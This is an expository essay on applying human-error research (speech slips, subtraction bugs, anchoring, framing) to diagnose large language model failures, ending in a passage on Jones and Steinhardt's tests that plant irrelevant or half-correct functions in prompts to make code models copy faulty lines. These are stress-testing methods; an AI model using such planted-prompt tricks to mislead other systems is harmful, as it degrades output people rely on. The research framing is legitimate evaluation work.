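# Using the Study of Human Error to Understand Failures of Large Language Models

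## How psychologists learn from human mistakes

Cognitive psychology is the study of how people perceive, remember, reason and use language. Nobody can watch these processes directly, so psychologists infer them from behaviour, such as how long people take over a task, what they remember and what they get wrong. Mistakes are most useful when many people, or one person many times, make the same kind of mistake under the same conditions. Since about 2022 researchers have applied this approach to large language models, the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, but its methods and vocabulary come from decades of work on people.

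A correct answer reveals little about how someone reached it. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) used the problem 305 − 117 in a study of school arithmetic. A child who answers 188 may have borrowed column by column as schools teach, counted up from 117, or subtracted 100 and then 17, since every sound method gives 188. A child who answers 98 can't have used any of these methods correctly, and if the same child also answers 78 for 306 − 138, very few procedures would give both answers.

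Errors reveal how people make judgments only when they are systematic, meaning that they recur in the same direction under the same conditions. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the example of judging distance. Sharp objects look closer, so people often overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on a clear day. Because the error changes direction with visibility, psychologists can infer that people use sharpness to judge distance. They couldn't infer this from someone who was just as inaccurate but guessed too long as often as too short in all weather.

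### Slips of the tongue

In a 1971 paper, the linguist Victoria Fromkin used errors she had collected from everyday speech to work out how speakers plan a sentence. One speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" said "a meeting arathon". The "m" moved from one word to another, which suggests that speakers handle individual sounds as separate pieces while they plan. The article also changed from "an" to "a" to fit "meeting", so the speaker must have settled its form after the "m" moved. The correct phrase would have been compatible with either order.

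In 1986, the psychologist Gary Dell built such patterns into a computational model. In the model, words and sounds are points in a network, and each active point passes some of its activation to its neighbours. A slip happens when the wrong sound is more active than the right one at the moment a sound is selected. Activation also flows backwards, from sounds to the words that contain them, which makes slips that form real words more likely. Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay had already found that preference in the laboratory in 1975. Speakers turn "barn door" into "darn bore" more readily than they turn "dart board" into "bart doard".

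In Dell's account, the backward flow takes time, so people who have to speak in a hurry should lose the preference for real words. Dell's experiments varied how long people had to respond, and the preference disappeared when they had to hurry. This is better evidence than the original collections could supply, because listeners who note down slips by ear overlook some kinds more than others, whereas an experimenter knows what each speaker was supposed to say. The model also implied this result before anyone had fitted it to the data.

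### Subtraction bugs

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, working at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, applied the same reasoning to children's arithmetic. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who, whenever a column came to ten or more, wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the other digit. He wrote 114 for 923 + 481, and 28,991 for 27,493 + 1,509. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his errors were random. Given a word problem about a family that had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go, he set up the right sum but answered 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

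Brown and Burton thought that children like this follow procedures very well, but that the procedures are wrong. They used the programmer's word "bug" for a small, precise change to a correct procedure. Their program BUGGY represented a skill such as subtraction as a network of sub-skills (finding the difference in a column, borrowing, borrowing across a zero), each with a correct version and some faulty ones. To diagnose a pupil, they replaced correct versions with faulty ones, singly or in combination, ran the program on the pupil's problems, and looked for the replacements that reproduced the pupil's answers.

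The 98 from VanLehn's example comes from a bug in borrowing across zero. To do 305 − 117 in columns, the child needs to take 7 from 5 and so must borrow. The next column holds a zero, so the child goes on to the 3 and reduces it to 2. At this point the zero should become a 9, and the child skips that step. The units give 15 − 7 = 8. The tens now read 0 − 1, so the child borrows again, reducing the 2 to 1, and gets 10 − 1 = 9. The hundreds give 1 − 1 = 0. The answer is 98. With 315 − 117 there is no zero to cross, and the same faulty procedure gives the correct answer. A different bug, always taking the smaller digit in a column from the larger, leads somewhere else entirely:

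| Sum | Correct answer | Zero not changed to 9 | Smaller digit from larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 305 − 117 | 188 | 98 | 212 |
| 306 − 138 | 168 | 78 | 232 |
| 315 − 117 | 198 | 198 | 202 |

A diagnosis of this sort is a strong claim because it predicts which sums the child will get right, which ones the child will get wrong, and every digit of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, therefore called a child's errors systematic only if some procedure produces them, and they accepted that a bug existed only if it generated the child's answers to an entire test.

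They had reason to be strict, because different bugs can produce the same wrong answer. Brown, Burton and their colleagues turned BUGGY into a game in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil and tried to name its bug. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13, set two similar sums, and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit: 7 + 5 makes 12, 1 + 2 makes 3, so the pupil writes 3 in the units column. This rule fitted all three answers, but it would make 21 + 39 equal 51, and the simulated pupil answered 15. The pattern became clear with bigger numbers, when the pupil answered 21 for 51 + 1,707, which is the total of all the digits in the sum. The team's first guess had fitted the earlier answers only because both rules give the same results on those sums.

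Researchers are less sure how many of children's errors are of this kind. Burton's later program, Debuggy, found 76 different subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. But Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, noted that programs of this type failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, had a program build faulty procedures from basic operations, without a list of known bugs. In data from 296 pupils, only 13% of the answers contained clear systematic mistakes, and the program reproduced 86% of those. Reproducing an answer does not prove that the child worked the same way, since a single digit 8 in a pupil's answer could have come from 2 + 6, 4 × 2 or 4 + 6 − 2.

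VanLehn also cautioned that a bug describes an error but does not explain it, and that a child may switch from one bug to another in the middle of a test. Brown and VanLehn proposed repair theory to explain these errors. In this theory, a pupil who lacks some step reaches an impasse, such as having to take one from zero, and improvises a way past it, perhaps by skipping the operation or backing up and trying another path. The pupil may improvise differently at the same impasse on a later sum. According to VanLehn, the theory predicted this switching between bugs before anyone had seen it in the data.

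Some bugs also seem to come from the way pupils were taught. Six of the 375 pupils with bugs always borrowed from the leftmost column, so they wrote 166 instead of 256 for 365 − 109. VanLehn attributed this to the subtraction courses he knew, which introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, where the leftmost column is also the next column to the left. Those examples would equally support the rule "always borrow from the tens", yet no pupil seems to have learned it. A good theory of learning has to explain why pupils make the first error but not the second.

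### Judgment under uncertainty

Tversky and Kahneman studied how adults estimate quantities and probabilities. They proposed that people use heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work well but fail in predictable ways. Such a failure is called a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of correctness.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment concerns anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a starting number. They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among participants who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. The number influenced the estimates even though participants had watched it come from a wheel, and paying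 people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this by insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number they have and stop moving too soon. They tested the idea with a task in which nobody supplies an anchor. One group of high school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group had the same product written from 1 up to 8. If students multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards too little, both groups should guess too low, and the group that starts with the small numbers should guess lower. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. This fits the explanation well, though the wheel of fortune may work through a different process. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler argued in 1997 that merely considering an anchor brings to mind facts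 that agree with it, which would also move the estimate towards the anchor.

To call any of these answers wrong, a researcher needs a normative standard, which is a rule for judging answers. For subtraction the standard is arithmetic, which nobody disputes. For probability it is usually Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a prior probability. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer or a lawyer. Some participants were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. A sketch should shift the odds by the same factor in both conditions, so the odds of "engineer" should be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first condition as in the second. The participants gave nearly the same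 probabilities in both. Even when a sketch was written to contain no useful information, they answered 0.5 in both conditions. With no sketch, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3.

Psychologists sometimes judge people's choices only by whether they are consistent. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people and participants choose between two programmes. As Jones and Steinhardt (2022) summarise the result in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, yet they prefer a two-in-three chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain. The options are the same in both versions, because saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400 and the gamble has the same odds. The error is changing the choice when only the wording has changed, which psychologists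 call the framing effect. Either choice is defensible on its own, since a person may reasonably like or dislike risk.

### Sorting errors, and sorting explanations

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, set out a widely used classification of errors in his 1990 book *Human Error*. In a slip, the person has a suitable plan but carries out an action wrongly, for example by writing 5 for 7 − 3 when they know better. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting, halfway through a subtraction, that one has already borrowed. A mistake is a fault in the plan itself. The child who writes 98 has made a mistake, because every step went as the child intended. Reason also distinguished mistakes in which people apply the wrong rule to a familiar problem from those in which they reason through an unfamiliar problem with incomplete knowledge.

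Slips are not always random, although VanLehn treated them as noise when he analysed subtraction. Fromkin's collection shows that slips of the tongue, such as "a meeting arathon", follow patterns even though nobody intends them.

A related distinction, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, is between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does under given test conditions. An expert who writes 7 − 3 = 5 still knows how to subtract. Tversky and Kahneman's participants used the proportions of engineers and lawyers when they had no other information, but stopped using them when they were given a sketch. A test that always included a sketch would have wrongly suggested that they couldn't use the proportions. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, make the general point that the phrasing of a question and the method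 of evaluation both affect performance, so one failure need not mean that competence is missing.

Explanations also differ in kind. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that researchers can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what counts as a correct solution. Marr used the example of a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and the rules of arithmetic capture that expectation. The algorithmic level describes the procedure the system follows and how it represents information. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. When a child subtracts, the problem might be described as finding a difference, the procedure as borrowing column by column, and the implementation as the activity of the child's neurons.

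Error patterns are mainly evidence about the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues also place them there, along with reaction times and similarity judgments. Error patterns don't show how a procedure is physically implemented. A child's brain and a 1970s computer running BUGGY can both produce the answer 98 by following essentially the same procedure.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Ku and colleagues observe that this objective is one of the few things about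 such a system that researchers understand well, because people wrote it down; researchers understand less about the procedures the network learns in order to meet it. The resulting model is good at continuing text but unreliable as an assistant, so developers add post-training, in which the model learns from example answers, people's ratings of its answers, or rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Many recent models also produce reasoning tokens, which are text the model writes before it gives its answer. The model uses this text when predicting later tokens, so it can work out an intermediate result, write it down and use it later, as a child does with the small digits above a subtraction.

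## When an error is evidence about a mechanism

Like Brown and Burton with their pupils, researchers who study a language model's mistakes see wrong answers and want to infer the procedure behind them. Their task is harder because the model learned from text that people wrote, and it may make a human mistake only because that text contains it. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

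### Three uses of the human analogy

Suppose someone asks a model how long a river is, and the model's estimate moves towards an unrelated number from earlier in the conversation. People's estimates do the same in anchoring experiments.

The least demanding use of this resemblance is to suggest failures to test for. An engineer who has read Tversky and Kahneman might put an irrelevant number before a question. If the number changes the model's estimate, the engineer has found a fault, whether or not the psychological theory fits the model or is even right about people. To be useful, the analogy only has to lead to faults more often than the engineer's other ideas do. Jones and Steinhardt used human biases this way to test code-writing models in 2022.

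The engineer may also want to diagnose the mechanism that moves the estimate. The model might start from the stray number and adjust too little, or it might treat the number as a hint, since people seldom mention numbers for no reason. These mechanisms need different remedies. A warning that the number is irrelevant might stop the model from treating it as a hint but do nothing about poor adjustment. Psychology supplies candidate mechanisms and experiments designed to tell them apart. But the diagnosis is about the model alone, so it could be right even if people turn out to work differently.

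The most ambitious use of research on human error is the shared-mechanism claim, that people and models make the same error for the same internal reason. To support it, a researcher must identify what causes the error in the model and in people, then show that the causes match. Psychologists still disagree about what causes anchoring in people, so nobody can establish the claim for anchoring at present, however much they learn about models. The claim would be valuable if true, because whatever strengthens or removes the bias in people should then do the same in models, and an experiment on a model might stand in for one on people. Jones and Steinhardt suggested that GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, could serve as a test-bed for human behaviour after they saw it change its choices with the framing of a question. That is a much bigger step than using human biases to find bugs, and their experiments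 weren't designed to support it.

### People as a reference system

Jones and Steinhardt call the human mind a reference system, meaning one that is "analogous to the ML [machine learning] models we study in some meaningful way." The idea comes from *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of blog posts about forecasting by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Steinhardt didn't trust forecasts that only extended current trends, because machine-learning systems had repeatedly gained new abilities as developers made them larger.

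As a remedy, Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, proposed reasoning from several "anchors", or classes of things broadly similar to future AI systems. The term is unrelated to anchoring bias. The obvious anchor is current systems. Another is people. A forecaster can list what people do well and current systems do badly, and expect later systems to catch up. A third is an imaginary perfect optimiser, which pursues its objective as effectively as possible.

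Steinhardt was wary of the human anchor. He wrote that reasoning from human behaviour has a track record that is "mixed at best", though it is intuitively very persuasive. In the comments he added that humans are a reference class with a single data point, and that people already think of intelligent agents in human terms, so they probably give the comparison too much weight without trying. He preferred to add other anchors rather than stop talking about humans. His weights in a later post, *Anchor weights for ML*, included 4 for current systems, 3 for complex systems (a broad class that includes brains, economies and ecosystems), 2 for thought experiments, and 0.3 for humans, which is under 3% of the total across all anchors.

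Some readers disagreed. One commenter argued that a system built to think belongs in a class with humans and almost nothing else, and that people who expected AI to resemble the brain had predicted the success of neural networks better than their critics. Another doubted that giving such comparisons a general weight means much, because a future system will probably resemble humans in some respects but not others.

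The second objection seems right. Steinhardt's weights are for forecasting AI in general. When predicting the mistakes of a text-trained model, people probably deserve far more weight than 3%, because the model learned from their writing. But that training also makes a human-like mistake weak evidence that the model works as people do. The study of the human mind can therefore suggest excellent tests for a model even if it is a poor guide to the model's mechanisms.

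The study of human error cannot suggest every test that researchers need. Jones and Steinhardt noted that models may err in ways that no familiar system does, and that researchers will also need "intrinsic" methods, which start from the model itself.

### How far an error should move a belief

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much an error reveals. In its simplest form, it compares two explanations:

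odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under explanation A ÷ probability of the evidence under explanation B)

The last term is called the likelihood ratio. An error that A predicts strongly still has a ratio close to 1 if B predicts it just as strongly.

The model whose river estimate moved towards a stray number might have adjusted too little, or it might have taken the number as a hint. Suppose someone thinks these explanations equally likely before the test and, using invented figures, that poor adjustment would produce the shift with probability 0.9 and hint-taking with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the probability of poor adjustment rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The test therefore establishes that the fault exists but provides almost no evidence about its cause.

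A better test borrows from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. The researcher tells the model that the number came from a random spin. If the model was treating the number as a hint (B), its estimate should now stay put, so the probability of a shift falls to, say, 0.2. If the model adjusts poorly (A), the probability remains 0.9. The test is worth running because either result would change the researcher's mind. Starting from even odds, the probability of poor adjustment rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, if the estimate still moves, and falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%, if it stays put.

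It would take 13 of the uninformative errors, each with a ratio of 1.125, to provide as much evidence as the single test with the wheel. Even that assumes that the errors are independent once the mechanism is fixed, which is doubtful if they come from 13 versions of the same question.

One example comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds an unopened bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to say what the finder thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed this story in 2023 by making the bag transparent, so that the finder could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, passed the original test but often failed the altered one, answering as if the finder still believed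 the label.

One diagnosis of GPT-3.5's error is that it had no representation of beliefs and had only learned how such stories usually end. Another is that it could represent beliefs but failed to work out that people can see through a transparent bag. Both predict the error. In 2025 Pi and colleagues spelled out what the altered details implied, such as that the finder could see the contents, and many of the errors on Ullman's tests disappeared. The second diagnosis predicts this improvement more strongly, so the result supports it. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a sentence stating that the finder can see the popcorn would also help a system that merely matches words.

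### Why imitation is always a candidate

The calculation with the wheel left out the possibility that a model shifts its estimate because it imitates people. Tversky and Kahneman's participants knew that their number came from a wheel, and it still influenced them. Thousands of textbooks and articles describe this result. A model that reproduces what people say in such situations would also shift its estimate, whether or not its number came from a wheel.

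Suppose imitation predicts the shift with probability 0.9, and all three explanations start out equally likely. After the wheel test, poor adjustment and imitation each have a probability of 45%, and hint-taking has 10%. The test makes hint-taking unlikely, but a researcher who considered only poor adjustment and hint-taking would have reported 82% confidence in poor adjustment.

Pretraining creates the same difficulty for any human-like error. If writers regularly made a certain mistake, a model that predicts their text well must also predict the mistake. Imitation therefore gives a high probability to almost any error that people commonly make in writing, so the likelihood ratio between imitation and a more interesting explanation tends to be close to 1.

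Imitation comes in a narrow and a broad form, and researchers test for them differently. In the narrow form, the model has memorised a particular experiment and its usual result, which researchers can check by writing new questions. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics raised this objection to GPT-4's human-level scores on false-belief tests, because the tests came from older publications that were probably in its training data. In a later study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks by hand, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Another team wrote a new set of theory-of-mind questions and found GPT-4 about 10 percentage points below people on every task. Memorised wording therefore can't explain all of GPT-4's success, though it may have inflated the earlier scores.

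New questions are much less useful for ruling out the broad form, in which the model has learned a general habit from human writing and applies it to questions nobody has asked before. For example, it may have learned that people's estimates stay close to numbers they have just seen. Researchers can test for this by checking whether models make errors that people make but rarely write down. Experiments in which vision-language models mix up the colours and shapes of objects in artificial pictures are interesting partly for this reason. Researchers can also change the training and see whether the error changes.

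Imitation explains where a behaviour came from, whereas poor adjustment explains how the model produces it. A network might learn to predict people's anchored estimates by storing typical answers, or by learning a procedure that starts from the given number and stops adjusting too soon. In the second case, both explanations would be true. Keller and Eisenmann make a related point against the argument that models only memorise patterns because their training objective is simple. They think this argument rests on misconceptions about optimisation, and they point to evidence that models contain internal circuits for reasoning in several steps. They are right that a simple objective doesn't guarantee a simple procedure. But a human-like answer doesn't guarantee a human-like procedure either, and the training objective gives researchers good reason to expect such an answer whichever procedure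 the model uses.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

Researchers can use the training objective to explain errors after the fact, but they can also try using it to predict them, as McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression means predicting the next token from the ones before it, and the "embers" are traces of that training in tasks that seem unrelated to it. This is the kind of intrinsic method Jones and Steinhardt had asked for, because it starts from what developers trained the model to do and needs no comparison with people.

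The argument again uses Bayes' rule. Given some input, a language model should favour the output for which P(output | input) is highest, and this is the same as the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how common the output is as a piece of text, whatever the question. It shouldn't matter for a task with exactly one right answer, because every wrong answer has P(input | output) = 0, so the product of the two factors is zero however common the answer is. But a trained network rarely gets these probabilities exactly right. If it gives some wrong answers a small chance of fitting the input, a common wrong answer can come out as more probable than a rare right one.

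One of the team's test sentences is in rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In code, the last word is "bjy". Suppose the model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and, wrongly, 0.01 if the word is "own", and that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end such a sentence. (The probabilities are again invented.) Then "owl" scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and "own" scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the model writes "own", as GPT-4 did. McCoy and colleagues claim that a system trained on this objective should behave roughly as if it did this multiplication, not that a network actually carries it out.

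"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that language models, because they are trained to predict the next word, would do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where how common the text is shouldn't matter. The paper tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decode a simple cipher. Some of the encoded sentences were ordinary ones from a news site, some had unlikely words swapped in, and some had those words shuffled as well, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Decoding takes the same steps in every case, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and only 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, it scored 97% on ordinary sentences and 53% on improbable ones.

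The most striking contrast came from counting. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. People write 30 much more often than 29. Accuracy generally fell as lists got longer, but it followed how common a number was more closely than how large it was. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by comparing common numbers with the rarer numbers one and two places above and below them, which kept the average size the same. Accuracy was still much higher for the common numbers.

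The team also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. It sorted numbers into ascending and descending order, which people ask for about equally often, with 82% and 80% accuracy. This suggests that the gap for words comes from how common each task is, and not from reverse order being harder.

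Accuracy figures like these are limited evidence, because many things can make a task harder. The best experiment in the paper tested a prediction about which wrong answer would appear. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in ordinary sentences with a similar but unlikely one, as with "owl", and then put the sentences into code. Both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one. For example, a sentence about the need to collaborate with otters came out as one about collaborating with others. Predictions of this kind made Brown and Burton's diagnoses convincing, because few other explanations would predict the same wrong answers.

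GPT-4's knowledge was weaker for a rarer cipher that shifts letters ten places, so the theory implies that its answers should depend almost entirely on how common a piece of text is. In some cases, GPT-4 did "decode" unrelated messages as famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

The theory doesn't account for every result. In another cipher, GPT-4 turned "This decision" into "This decryption", a much rarer word. McCoy and colleagues think words from the instructions, which mentioned ciphers, influenced the answer. They had also expected rare inputs to cause some difficulty, though less than rare outputs. The effects were mostly small, and in two of the four counting comparisons they were slightly in the opposite direction.

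The team claimed only that some cases are harder for such models than others, not that GPT-4 was incapable of these tasks. They had asked for answers directly, without step-by-step reasoning. When they did ask for it on the cipher, decoding improved a good deal, but GPT-4 still did better on probable sentences than on improbable ones.

These results also matter for the claim that models and people share a mechanism. McCoy and colleagues recommend working out what a model is like on its own terms before comparing it with people. Tests made for people mostly reveal the mistakes that people make, so a researcher who uses only those tests will miss failures peculiar to models and overestimate the resemblance. For example, a psychologist would have little reason to test whether adults count to 30 more reliably than to 29. McCoy and colleagues did not test people, but they suspect that people would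 also read "owl" as "own", but that they would be much less affected by probability on most of the other tasks.

### A retest on a reasoning model

If these errors come from the training objective, changing the objective should change the errors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had also trained to reason at length before answering. This training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

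The new model was much better, especially at rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the usual first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so the team looked for it in two other ways. They made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", and o1-preview again did clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. They also counted its reasoning tokens. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported its length, which researchers can use much as psychologists use people's reaction times. The model used far more tokens for the second-letter acronyms than for the first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right. On three of the five pairs of tasks,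 however, the lengths were almost the same.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that both kinds of training had affected o1's behavior. The results are consistent with this view, but also with others, because OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it trained o1. A cleaner test would change only one part of the training. The scores are also more than two years old, and current models are far more capable. A researcher repeating the work now would probably need harder items, or measures such as reasoning length, because near-perfect accuracy could hide any remaining pattern.

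### What evidence at each level can support

*Embers of Autoregression* starts from the training objective, most psychological experiments start from the model's answers, and other researchers examine the network directly. Ku and colleagues use Marr's three levels of analysis to distinguish what each approach is good for.

Predictions from the training objective and comparisons with a normative standard belong to the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for these probabilities in 2024, the totals regularly differed from zero, in a pattern that resembled people's. When they repeated a question, GPT-4's answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do. Results like these can show that a model's judgments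 are incoherent, but not how it arrives at them. The similarity in how answers vary is especially weak evidence of a common procedure, because almost any noisy process would vary less near 0 and 1, where the answers have little room to move.

At the algorithmic level, which concerns the procedure a system uses, error patterns are one of several ways to infer hidden structure from behaviour. Another is to collect similarity ratings. People judge musical notes to be less alike the further apart they are, except that notes an octave apart seem alike again, so a map of their judgments forms a spiral. GPT-3's ratings produced the same shape. This supports a claim about how the model organises notes when it answers questions about them. It also shows that two systems can arrive at similar representations by different routes, since GPT-3 must have learned about octaves from text rather than sound.

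Another method is to test for associations that don't appear in a model's answers to direct questions. When researchers asked GPT-4 whether women are poor managers, it warned against stereotypes. But when they had it match words to the names Julia and Ben, it often matched "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. Post-training had changed its direct answers more than the underlying associations, so a researcher who relied on direct questions would have missed them.

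At the implementation level, researchers study the activity of the network's artificial neurons. Ku and colleagues distinguish evidence that a model contains some information from evidence that the model uses it. If a pattern of activity goes along with, say, the position of the pieces in a board game, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to intervene, for example by activation patching, which means copying activity from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes. Neuroscientists can do something comparable in animals by switching particular neurons on and off with light, but they have nothing as precise for human volunteers.

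GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 could be studied at all three levels. From the training objective, we can predict that the model will miscount when the answer is a rare number, but not whether it makes a rough estimate and settles on a familiar number nearby, or counts correctly and goes wrong only when it writes the answer. Patterns in the wrong answers might distinguish these two explanations, since the errors of a rough estimate should grow with the length of the list. Activation patching could test more directly whether the network holds a correct count that fails to reach the output. Outside researchers would need to do this on a model with published weights, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's.

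The shared-mechanism claim has to be that networks and brains follow the same procedure, which is Marr's algorithmic level. Their physical parts obviously differ, and solving the same problem isn't enough, because two systems can do that in unrelated ways. The evidence about which procedures people follow is mostly behavioural. Marr's scheme may not fit neural networks neatly either. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that such networks blur the line between a procedure and the machinery that carries it out, and that some cognitive scientists doubt whether much of human behaviour has a tidy functional explanation. A trained network doesn't come with a readable list of steps like BUGGY's subtraction procedure, which anyone could compare with a child's work, so researchers have to decide which of the network's billions of operations count as a step.

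## An early test case: code-writing models and human biases

In 2022, Jones and Steinhardt tested models that write computer programs because they wanted to study errors that nobody could dispute. A computer can run a program and check the result, whereas readers may disagree about whether a summary is good. A model can also write a program in many ways, so the same fault, such as deleting the wrong files, can appear in many programs that look nothing alike. Counting one particular wrong answer would miss most cases, so Jones and Steinhardt looked for kinds of error and used human biases to guess what those kinds might be.

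They mainly studied Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. They repeated some experiments on CodeGen, a model from Salesforce. Both models can complete a file that a programmer has started. Most of the tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that OpenAI had published with Codex. Each problem gives the name and inputs of a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) and describes in English what it should do. A solution counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests. Codex solved 32.9% of the unaltered problems and CodeGen 25.6%.

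### The three-step method

Each experiment followed the same three steps:

1. Change the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect the right answer, but should cause trouble if the model has the suspected fault.
2. Measure whether the model solves fewer problems.
3. Check whether its output carries the mark of that fault, such as a line copied from an irrelevant part of the prompt.

The third step serves the same purpose as Brown and Burton's predictions of wrong answers, but it is a much looser test because it may check for only one copied line.

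An earlier post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, shows how a score alone can mislead. Its author gave several questions from psychology to small models, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights. One question tested for the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. The models seemed to avoid the fallacy, but when the author swapped the two options, the results showed that the models were choosing by position regardless of content.

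### Adding an irrelevant function

Jones and Steinhardt drew on the framing effect to hypothesize that Codex might rely on irrelevant parts of a prompt. Above each HumanEval problem, they put a function with the name and description of another randomly chosen problem, but with a single useless line as its body. In one example, the added function is supposed to add two numbers but only prints "Hello world", and the real task is to join strings. Codex could do this task without the added function, but with it, Codex wrote a second function that prints "Hello world".

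They tried five such lines:

| Planted line | Codex: problems solved | Codex: output contains the line | CodeGen: problems solved | CodeGen: output contains the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% | 1.5% | 79.3% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% | 2.1% | 78.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% | 4.2% | 72.6% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% | 3.6% | 64.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% | 11.0% | 58.2% |

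On average, the planted line appeared in 81% of Codex's outputs, compared with 4.5% when the problems were unaltered. Codex sometimes wrote `return False` even when the problem specified a different type of result.

This experiment is only loosely linked to human framing, because it added unrelated material without changing the task description. Codex may also have repeated some of these lines because of patterns in ordinary code. Programmers use `pass`, which does nothing, and `raise NotImplementedError`, which stops the program with an error, as placeholders for code they haven't written yet. Unfinished functions often appear near each other, so a model trained on such files should predict another placeholder. This explanation works less well for "Hello world", which Codex still repeated most of the time, apparently by simple copying.

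### Adding a nearly correct function

For anchoring, Jones and Steinhardt planted a function that was partly right. They took the first few lines of a correct solution and finished it with lines that did something else. Below this they put the real problem, followed by the same correct opening lines, and left Codex to continue. In one case the task was to return the items that two lists have in common, in order. With clearer variable names and a shorter description, the prompt was:

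```python
def common(first, second):
    found = set()
    for item in first:
        for var in [first, second]:
            print(var)

def common(first, second):
    """Return the shared items, sorted."""
    found = set()
    for item in first:
```

Codex continued it like this:

```python
        for var in [first, second]:
            if item in var:
                found.add(item)
    return sorted(found)
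```

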